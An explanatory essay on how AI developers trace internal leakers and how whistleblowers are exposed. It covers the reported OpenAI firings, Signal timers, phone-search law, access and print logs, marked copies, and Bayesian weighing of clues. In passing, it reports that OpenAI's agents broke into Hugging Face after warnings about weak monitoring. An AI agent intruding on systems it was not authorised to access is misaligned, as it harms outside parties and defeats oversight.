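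Contact with Redwood was not unusual in itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let Redwood and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal records. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reports that the outsiders had access for six days. Anyone searching the phones of OpenAI's safety staff that month should have expected to find contact with outside researchers.

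### What each side has told the public

OpenAI's first statement accused the three of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and breaking the company's trust (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). In a statement on 9 October, it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

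The three dispute this, and each says the company gave a different reason. Korbak was told verbally that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni was told that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang was told the reason was opening an executive's email. Wang had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, which IT had not done. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, adds that Wang described opening the email by accident and reporting it within minutes.

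The three deny giving *The Information* its story or sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their letter, they say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also maintain that they acted within the working norms of the time. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information, which could include sending a harmless document without the right approval. The three deny leaking secrets. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had encouraged informal contact with outside researchers and then began to enforce its written rules more strictly, as the letter suggests. But OpenAI has published neither the rules it relied on nor the messages it objected to. It also has not publicly accused the three of leaking the Astra story. Press accounts differ about the subject of the information.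 It was model designs according to the Free Press Journal, and the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites.

OpenAI has reasons to take leaks seriously. Police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The company had also dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the document was a harmless brainstorming paper shared with three outside researchers.

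Critics point to the timing of the dismissals. Koch, who supports AI whistleblowers, notes that two days earlier OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The three fear their dismissals will be used to justify giving such evaluators less access. OpenAI replied that it remained committed to bringing evaluators in.

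### Whether the three are whistleblowers

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote within days that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right.

If, as the three researchers say, they gave outsiders nothing confidential, they made no unauthorised disclosure that a whistleblower law could protect. They would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for objections they raised internally. According to the Free Press Journal, the *Journal* describes all three as pressing OpenAI from within to let people, including outsiders, see how its models work. Whether California law covers that depends on what they reported and to whom.

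Casar led the House Democrats' letter of 29 October, which contains eleven sets of questions. The lawmakers ask what the three shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also ask whether OpenAI has fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they ask the company to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Citing *The New York Times*, they note that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models months before the Hugging Face break-in. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time.

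According to Constantin, the lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

### A contact and a timer as evidence

None of these accounts describes OpenAI breaking Signal's encryption, intercepting messages or obtaining data from Signal. The owners reportedly unlocked their phones, and an unlocked phone has to show its owner whom they have been talking to. Sealed sender could have hidden the researchers' names from Signal's server, but Greenblatt's name would still have been visible on their screens.

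Disappearing messages are meant to limit what someone can read in this situation. A Signal user can set a timer for a chat, from seconds to weeks. Signal then deletes each message from the sender's phone that long after they send it, and from the recipient's phone that long after they read it. The timer deletes only messages, so the chat itself can stay in the list, with the other person's name at the top and the timer in its settings.

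A person holding the phone may learn, without reading any messages, that the two people have been in contact over Signal and that their messages were set to disappear. An investigator who already suspects a leak may take that setting as a sign of guilt.

A disappearing-message timer is weaker evidence of leaking if many innocent employees use one too. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular employee leaked, and that 90% of leakers would use a timer. If 60% of innocent employees who talk to outside researchers also use one, finding a timer raises the chance of guilt only to about 14%. If 10% of them do, it rises to 50%. AI safety researchers are probably closer to the first case, because they work on sensitive subjects, know a lot about security, and have good reasons not to keep years of messages on a phone that someone could steal.

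The timer may not have been the employee's choice. Either person in a one-to-one Signal chat can set it, and users can also set a default for every new chat they start. The press accounts don't establish who turned on the timers in the chats with Greenblatt.

Timers can also hurt an innocent person. If Dana's chat with an outside researcher was about a published paper, the messages would prove it, but the timer deletes them after a week. Dana then has to explain an empty chat to an employer who may not believe the explanation. But if Dana kept every message, the employer would read them all.

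It is also uncertain how much weight OpenAI gave the chats. The headline of Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) presents them as the cause of the dismissals, but none of the reasons the three said they were given mentioned Signal or disappearing messages. OpenAI's public statements refer only to sensitive information. The chats may have been the decisive evidence, or they may have confirmed a decision based on something else, such as Wang's access to the executive's inbox.

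Courts look more harshly on timers once there is a legal duty to preserve evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the operators of an alleged pyramid scheme, who had switched to Signal and turned on automatic deletion soon after learning they were under investigation. They then removed the app before handing over their phones for examination. In 2021 a federal judge in Arizona ruled that the court could presume the lost messages were unfavourable to them. An insider who expects to sue an employer, or to be sued, has the same duty and should ask a lawyer before a timer deletes anything relevant.

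### When an employer may ask to see a phone

Police in the United States generally need a warrant to search someone's phone, under a 2014 Supreme Court decision. That rule does not bind private companies, but a company has no power to search an employee's phone by force. It can ask and threaten the employee's job, so the practical questions are whether the law allows it to ask and what happens if the employee refuses.

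California restricts both. Section 980 of its Labor Code, which legislators passed in 2012 after employers began asking job applicants for their Facebook passwords, covers "personal social media". The definition is much wider than the name and includes instant messages, text messages and email. An employer may not require or request that an employee do any of the following:

- disclose a username or password for a personal account
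- open a personal account in the employer's presence
- divulge the contents of one

As an exception, an employer may ask an employee to disclose personal messages that it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, as long as it uses them only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

Lawyers could argue over what this exception covers. On a narrow reading, a company investigating a leak may ask Dana for specific messages to a specific person, but may not ask Dana to open Signal while a security officer watches, because the law prohibits that separately and the exception mentions only divulging. On a broader reading, opening the app is one way of divulging what is in it, so the exception covers that too. Few published court decisions address this question.

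The reported request at OpenAI is a borderline case. A suspected leak of model designs is the kind of misconduct the exception was written for. If the company already had reason to suspect messages to Greenblatt, asking for those messages would be easier to defend than asking someone to unlock a phone and show their chats to find out whom they talk to. Which of these happened is not public, nor is the wording of the request, and section 980 would matter only if California law governed the three researchers' employment.

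Refusing is risky, even though the law forbids an employer from punishing someone for refusing a request that breaks section 980. If a court later decides that the request was lawful, that protection does not apply, and most American employees can be dismissed for almost any reason. Dana would have to decide in the meeting, without knowing how a court would rule. Asking for the request in writing, and for time to consult a lawyer, would at least create a record of what the company wanted.

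The right to privacy in California's constitution also applies to private companies. A court would weigh how serious the intrusion was against the company's reasons for it, and consider whether the company could have used a less intrusive method. Looking for one conversation with one person intrudes far less than scrolling through a phone that also contains messages to a doctor, a union organiser or a lawyer.

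Federal law on stored messages offers less help. In 2009 a New Jersey jury found that a restaurant's managers had broken this law by reading a private online group, using a password that an employee had felt pressured to give them. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the law does not cover messages stored on a phone itself. Under that ruling, it would not protect Signal messages, which are stored on the phone.

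Employees have much weaker rights over company-owned equipment. Section 980 lets an employer demand the password to a work device. In 2011 a California appeals court held that emails an employee had sent to a lawyer from a work account on a work computer were not confidential, because the employer had warned in its policy that it might read them. New Jersey's highest court reached the opposite result in 2010 for an employee who had used a personal email account on a work laptop. The laptop had automatically saved copies of the messages, and the employer recovered them after the employee left. The court held that the messages were privileged, but the employer's lawyers had already read some of them.

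A management profile or a phone allowance may come with an agreement to let the company inspect the phone. That agreement might not override section 980, but it weakens any later argument that the employee expected privacy.

Employers in Europe need more justification before they monitor staff. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017 that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer monitored his Yahoo Messenger messages and then dismissed him. The engineer knew that the company banned personal use of its equipment, but it had not told him beforehand how extensive its monitoring was or that it might read the messages themselves. The court said national courts should check whether the employer gave notice, had a legitimate reason and could have used a less intrusive method. Employees' consent also carries less weight under EU data protection law because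 they may not feel free to refuse, so a developer in Dublin could not easily justify searching an employee's phone on the grounds that the employee had unlocked it.

A company with a real leak to investigate can ask an independent examiner to search the phone instead. The two sides agree on names, dates and search terms, and the examiner passes on only what matches. Lawyers often use this arrangement in lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. Such a search would let a developer look for a file of its model designs without learning that the same employee had written to a regulator.

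## Access logs, marked documents and the shrinking list of suspects

An employer can look for an insider without seeing anyone's phone by starting from the report itself, or from something it led to, such as a news story or a regulator's letter. The security team finds the internal files that contain the same facts, lists everyone who opened them, and looks for ways to shorten the list.

### What the logs contain

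Thirty people opened the full report on the failed containment test. Suppose the developer also put a two-page summary on an internal site that all 2,000 employees could read, and 120 of them opened it. Dana used only facts from the summary, and a regulator's letter to the company later repeated some of them. The company's logs might include these entries:

| Log | Entry for 3 November | What an investigator might infer |
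|---|---|---|
| Search | 11:02, Dana Reyes searched for "containment" | Dana went looking for the document |
| File access | 11:03, Dana Reyes opened the summary | Dana knew the facts in the letter |
| Print | 11:14, Dana Reyes printed two pages | Dana may have taken a copy home |

None of this is suspicious by itself, since the company put the summary there for people to read. Investigators tend to look for activity that doesn't fit the person's job, such as a payroll clerk searching for containment tests.

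Workplace printers routinely log the name of each file and who printed it, according to The Intercept's *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026). Some print systems also keep the contents. PaperCut, for example, has an optional archive that saves an image of every page, and employees may not know that their company has turned it on.

Access logs also omit people who learned the same facts elsewhere, such as an engineer who saw the summary on a slide or heard about it at lunch. If an employee asks an internal AI assistant about the test, the log may show the assistant's account instead of the employee's, depending on the company's setup.

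### Reality Winner

In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence facility in Georgia, sent a top-secret report to a news outlet, The Intercept. That was a crime and not a lawful safety report, but an AI developer could follow the same steps with its own logs. An FBI agent's affidavit, *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), describes how investigators found her:

1. On 30 May the outlet asked the agency about the document and gave it a copy.
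2. The pages in the copy looked folded or creased, so the agency suspected that someone had printed them and carried them out.
3. The agency checked its logs and found that six people had printed the report.
4. It searched the six people's desk computers. Only Winner had exchanged emails with the outlet.
5. On 3 June the agent questioned Winner at home, and she admitted printing the report and posting it.

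The emails were weaker evidence than they sound. In a second affidavit, *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), the agent explained that Winner had apparently used a personal Gmail account to ask for podcast transcripts, and that the outlet had confirmed a subscription. The emails dated from the end of March, five weeks before the date of the secret report, so they could not have been about it. They showed only that one of the six people followed the outlet, which would have meant very little on a list of thousands.

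Garrick had other clues too. Winner had searched the agency's system for terms that led to the report, which was unrelated to her job. It was the only intelligence report she printed that month. A reporter at the outlet had also texted photographs of the document to a contractor he knew, asking whether it was genuine and mentioning that it had arrived postmarked Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. The contractor told the agency about the exchange. Winner pleaded guilty in 2018, and a judge sentenced her to more than five years in prison.

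Like any recipient, the outlet needed to check the document, but it could have asked about the facts without showing the agency its copy or telling anyone where the envelope came from.

### Aurelio Perez-Lugones

A more recent case involved much more detailed print records. In January 2026 a grand jury indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a US government contractor, on five counts of passing on classified information and one of keeping it. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* notes that an indictment is not a finding of guilt.

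*Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (Johnson, 2026) sets out the FBI's allegation that on 28 October 2025 Perez-Lugones took screenshots of a top-secret report, pasted them into a Word document and printed it. A basic print log would have shown only the name "Microsoft Word – Document1". But his employer could also retrieve copies of the printed pages, including the screenshots. One screenshot cut off one of the report's four final bullet points, and three days later *The Washington Post* quoted the other three.

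The missing bullet point is weaker evidence than it seems. If a newspaper had the complete report and chose three of the four points at random, it would leave out that one a quarter of the time. The match is therefore only about four times as likely if the newspaper worked from this printout as if it worked from a complete copy.

The dates are stronger evidence. Johnson matched five reports to five articles:

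| Perez-Lugones allegedly | The *Post* published an article |
|---|---|
| Printed a report on 28 October | 31 October |
| Printed a summary on 5 November | 11 November |
| Printed a report on 4 December | 8 December |
| Viewed a report on 5 January | 6 January |
| Viewed a report on 8 January | 9 January |

One such match could easily be a coincidence, but five would be hard to explain that way unless he opened so many reports that some were bound to match. The affidavit does not give the total number of reports he opened.

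An insider who reports more than once faces the same problem. Suppose Dana sends three reports over a year, each based on a different file, and 120 of the 2,000 employees opened each file. If people opened the files independently, about seven of Dana's colleagues would have opened the first two, and probably none would have opened all three (the expected number is 0.4). The real overlap would be larger because people on the same team read the same files.

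Perez-Lugones allegedly wrote to the reporter on Signal, with messages set to disappear after a day. When FBI agents stopped him on 8 January, he agreed to a search and unlocked his phone, and that day's messages were still on it. The agents had watched him for nearly four weeks without seeing him meet the reporter, so they concluded that he was sending the material electronically.

On 14 January agents searched the reporter's home and took a phone, a watch and two laptops, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026). The reporter had recently written about developing more than 1,000 government sources, so the search may have worried many people who had no connection to Perez-Lugones.

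### Marked copies and printer dots

The cropped screenshot marked one copy by accident. An employer can mark copies deliberately by giving each reader a slightly different version. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker with emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Each gap has two possible values, so seven gaps allow 2⁷, or 128, different copies, enough for all 120 readers of the summary.

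A company can also vary the wording, such as by writing "began" in some copies and "started" in others. If the wording varies in seven places and a news story quotes three of them, only one copy in eight will match all three, which leaves about fifteen of the 120 readers. Other marks are invisible, such as characters with no width or a faint pattern on the screen that encodes the employee's account. All these marks identify a copy or an account, but they do not establish who passed the document on, because people forward documents and leave printouts on desks.

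Many colour laser printers add their own marks to documents. After The Intercept published scans of Winner's document, readers found a pattern of tiny yellow dots on them. Errata Security's *How The Intercept Outed Reality Winner* (2017) reported that the dots encoded the printer's serial number and a time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017. The date matches the one in Garrick's affidavits.

EFF pointed out that the arrest affidavit does not mention the printer's tracking dots and that they may have played no part in identifying Winner, though people often say they gave her away. The agency didn't need them, since its own print records had already reduced the list to six people. According to EFF, the dots come from secret agreements between governments and printer makers, originally to catch counterfeiters. Some newer printers slightly shift dots that are already part of the printed image instead of adding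 visible ones, so EFF advises people to assume that any colour laser printer has some kind of tracking.

### File properties and writing style

The information that programs automatically add to files can identify people. A Word document commonly stores the author's name and when it was created and last edited. If Dana writes an unsigned report at home, the author field may still contain "Dana Reyes". A phone photograph can include the phone's model and location, and a screenshot may show a clock, a profile picture or the names of open tabs.

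Even without an author field, plain text contains the writer's habits. Analysts count how often common words, punctuation marks and spellings appear in a text, then compare the counts with those from each suspect's writing. In an early study, statisticians used this method on the Federalist Papers, essays from the 1780s whose authorship historians disputed. Alexander Hamilton used the word "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison hardly ever used it.

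A team led by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan tried a similar method in 2012 on 100,000 blogs. Given a few anonymous posts, its program identified the right blogger more than 20% of the time. An employer has an easier task in some ways, because it may have only 120 suspects and years of email from each. But a two-page report on a technical subject is a small sample, and people write differently in formal reports than in chats with colleagues.

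The employer also needs the insider's own words. If Dana writes to a newspaper, the company normally sees only the journalist's article. A report to an internal hotline is riskier because the company receives the original text. An outside firm running the hotline could reduce this risk by passing on a summary instead.

### OpenAI's leak-finding tool

OpenAI reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks, automating the first steps of such a search. The original account, *Source* (Palazzolo) in *The Information*, relied on one unnamed person. According to that account, the tool compares news articles with access logs. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes the output as a set of possible sources. The tool finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them.

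Nobody has published figures on the tool's accuracy, and The Decoder found it unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone with it. The outlet suggested the tool might be based on an internal agent that OpenAI's engineers had described two weeks earlier in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026). That agent explores the company's data on employees' behalf, so it could plausibly be used this way, but the connection is a guess.

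A tool like this could reliably find the right document without doing much to narrow down who leaked it. If 120 people opened the summary, a perfect match between the summary and a news story still leaves 120 suspects. The tool could also pick the wrong document, since several files may contain the same fact and a journalist may have combined details from several people. OpenAI could measure the error rate by running the tool on stories whose sources it already knows, such as authorised interviews.

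Even an inaccurate tool changes an employer's incentives, because it reduces the effort of identifying a source, one of the factors in the game-theory model by Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues. If a search that once took a team a week now takes a few minutes, a company might run one after every minor story. AIWI records that EFF called for transparency about the tool and that legal scholars raised questions about it under California labour law.

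### Combining several clues

Investigators seldom have one decisive clue. They usually have several weak ones, and Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine them.

The calculation uses odds. If 120 people opened the summary and each is equally likely to be the source, Dana's probability is 1 in 120, so the odds are 1 to 119. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of finding the clue if Dana is the source divided by the chance of finding it if Dana is not. For three clues with ratios *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃,

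new odds = old odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

and odds of *x* to *y* correspond to a probability of *x*/(*x* + *y*). Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Clue about Dana | Chance if Dana is the source | Chance if Dana is not | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the summary | Starting point | Starting point | None | 1 to 119 | 0.8% |
| Printed it | 45% | 5% | 9 | 9 to 119 | 7% |
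| Knows people at an outside safety group | 60% | 5% | 12 | 108 to 119 | 48% |
| Criticised the test in internal chat | 50% | 10% | 5 | 540 to 119 | 82% |

Together, the three clues make Dana the probable source, though none would justify an accusation by itself. Printing the summary, for example, raises the probability that Dana is the source to only 7%.

The starting number matters as much as the clues do. The next table applies the same three clues to lists of different lengths:

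| People who opened the file | After one clue | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64% | 96% | 99% |
| 30 | 24% | 79% | 95% |
| 120 | 7% | 48% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 5% | 21% |

The first row helps explain the Winner case. With only six people on the list, one clue with a ratio of 9, even one as ordinary as a podcast subscription, makes someone the probable source.

If employers accused a hundred people who each had an 82% probability of being the source, about eighteen would be innocent. The 82% figure also depends on the source being on the list. If there is a 30% chance that the source heard the facts in a meeting and never opened the summary, Dana's probability falls to 76%.

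Dana's probability would fall much further, to about 45%, if the company checked a second employee and found all three clues again. The second employee would have the same probability. A security team that stops searching once it finds a good match would miss that person. To be fair to Dana, the team has to run the same checks on everyone, which means searching the records of many more innocent people.

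### How the calculation can accuse the wrong person

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that matching one clue doesn't make a person more likely to match another, whether or not that person is the source. Clues often aren't independent. People who know someone at a safety group probably care about safety, so they are also more likely to criticise a failed test. If half of the innocent employees with such contacts had criticised it, the third clue would have a ratio of 50% to 50%, or 1, and Dana's probability would stay at 48%.

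The error is much worse for someone whose job produces all the clues. Suppose Sam, one of the 120, is employed to brief outside safety groups. Sam printed the summary to prepare for a meeting, talks to safety groups every week and criticised the test in chat because reviewing tests is part of the job. The company's formula gives Sam the same 82% as Dana.

Sam should be compared with innocent people who do the same job. Nearly all of them would print the summary and know people at safety groups, so those two clues have ratios of about 1. If 40% of them would criticise the test, compared with 50% of sources, the third clue has a ratio of 1.25. Sam's probability is then about 1%, barely higher than at the start. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 gave this kind of explanation, saying that talking to METR was part of the job.

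AI could make this error more common. A tool with access to email and Slack can find far more clues than a person could, and many of them will be traces of the same fact. A calendar entry, an email thread and a lunch receipt from one meeting with a safety group are one clue. Treating them as three independent clues, each with a ratio of 12, would multiply the odds by 1,728.

Suspicion can also harm employees the company never accuses. Sam might lose access to sensitive projects or miss a promotion without learning why. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues describe an extreme example from the British construction industry, where more than forty firms each paid £3,000 a year to use a secret blacklist. It contained over 3,000 names, including whistleblowers and people who had raised health and safety concerns. Because they didn't know about the list, they couldn't correct mistakes in it.

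### Why developers keep logs

An AI developer that kept no access logs would be irresponsible. The weights of a leading model cost a great deal to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Logs may be the only way to discover a theft months later and work out what the thief took. Developers also need logs to investigate their own AI agents, as OpenAI found after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

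Insiders do steal secrets. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Peter Williams, a director at a US company that makes hacking tools, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets worth $35 million and selling them to a Russian broker, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025). The broker's clients included the Russian government.

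An insider's safety concern may be that the company's security is too weak. Before OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, he wrote a memo warning that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the dismissal was unrelated to the memo, according to Digital Trends. An insider worried about such theft would presumably want more logging.

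The company therefore cannot protect insiders by deleting its logs, but it can restrict who searches them and for what purpose.

### Limits on log searches

The people who search logs are insiders too, and some of them abuse their position. Nathan Laatsch worked in IT for the US Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to passing defence secrets to a foreign government, as Cullum (2026) reported in *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. Williams's employer put him in charge of investigating the leak he had caused. A developer therefore has a security reason, as well as a fairness reason, to log every search of its logs and have a separate team review the searches.

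Leak investigations can also expose lawful reports. Around 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration installed monitoring software on the computers of several of its scientists, whom it suspected of leaking confidential information about medical devices. The scientists had been warning that the agency was approving unsafe devices, and the software captured their messages to lawyers and members of Congress. In 2012 the federal office that protects government whistleblowers urged agencies to make sure monitoring did not discourage staff from reporting wrongdoing.

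A company could reduce this risk by requiring investigators to write down what they are looking for before they search. An investigator looking for stolen weights rarely needs to know who read a safety summary. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, nearly 400,000 times the size of Dana's 5.2-megabyte test report. The security team can search for transfers that large without looking at who opened small documents. Searching by size works less well for research secrets, since a description of a new training method might fit on one page.

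The outside lawyer who approves comparisons with hotline reports could also approve any search for who read a safety document. A board committee could do this instead, but not an executive whose decisions the report criticises. The approver could first allow a search that returns only counts. If 120 people opened the summary and nine of them printed it, everyone might agree that the search is pointless. The approver would release names only if there was separate evidence of theft or another serious breach.

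The approver could also forbid investigators from using certain clues. Contact with a regulator or a lawyer should not count against anyone, because the law protects much of that contact and an employer should not discourage the rest. A company could treat contact with safety groups the same way for staff whose jobs require it. Before accusing anyone, investigators should have to run the same checks on everyone on the list and ask the suspect for an innocent explanation, which Sam could quickly give.

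The company can allow emergency searches of transfers in progress and review the searches afterwards, since a thief could finish copying files while the security team waits for approval. Finding the author of a safety report is harder to justify as an emergency. A thief might also file a safety report as cover, so the rule should restrict searches for the report's author without giving that person immunity for anything else.

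Few laws require all these rules. In Germany, an elected works council must agree before a company introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour, so a developer with a works council in Munich would have to negotiate over such searches. A California developer would mostly be adopting the rules voluntarily. Employees would have more reason to trust the rules if an outside auditor checked the search records and published how many searches the company had run and why.

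### Letting more people read safety findings

A developer can also protect insiders by letting more employees know about safety problems. With 2,000 readers instead of 120, the three clues would imply a 21% probability that Dana is the source, instead of 82%.

The company would have to email the summary to everyone or present it at a staff meeting, so that knowing about the failed test would no longer single anyone out. Permission to read the summary isn't enough, because all 2,000 employees already had permission and the log listed only the 120 who opened the file. Sharing it this way would also give more people a chance to notice that the company had misjudged the danger.

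Wider access makes leaks more likely, and some findings are dangerous to share. A report on how a model helped design a pathogen should stay with the few people who need it. The company could still tell all staff that the model failed a safety test, what the safety framework requires after a failure, and what managers decided. Those facts would often be enough for a regulator to start asking questions.

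Dana would benefit only if the safety report contained nothing beyond what everyone had received. If Dana included even one figure that appeared only in the full test report, the list of suspects would shrink from 2,000 to 30.
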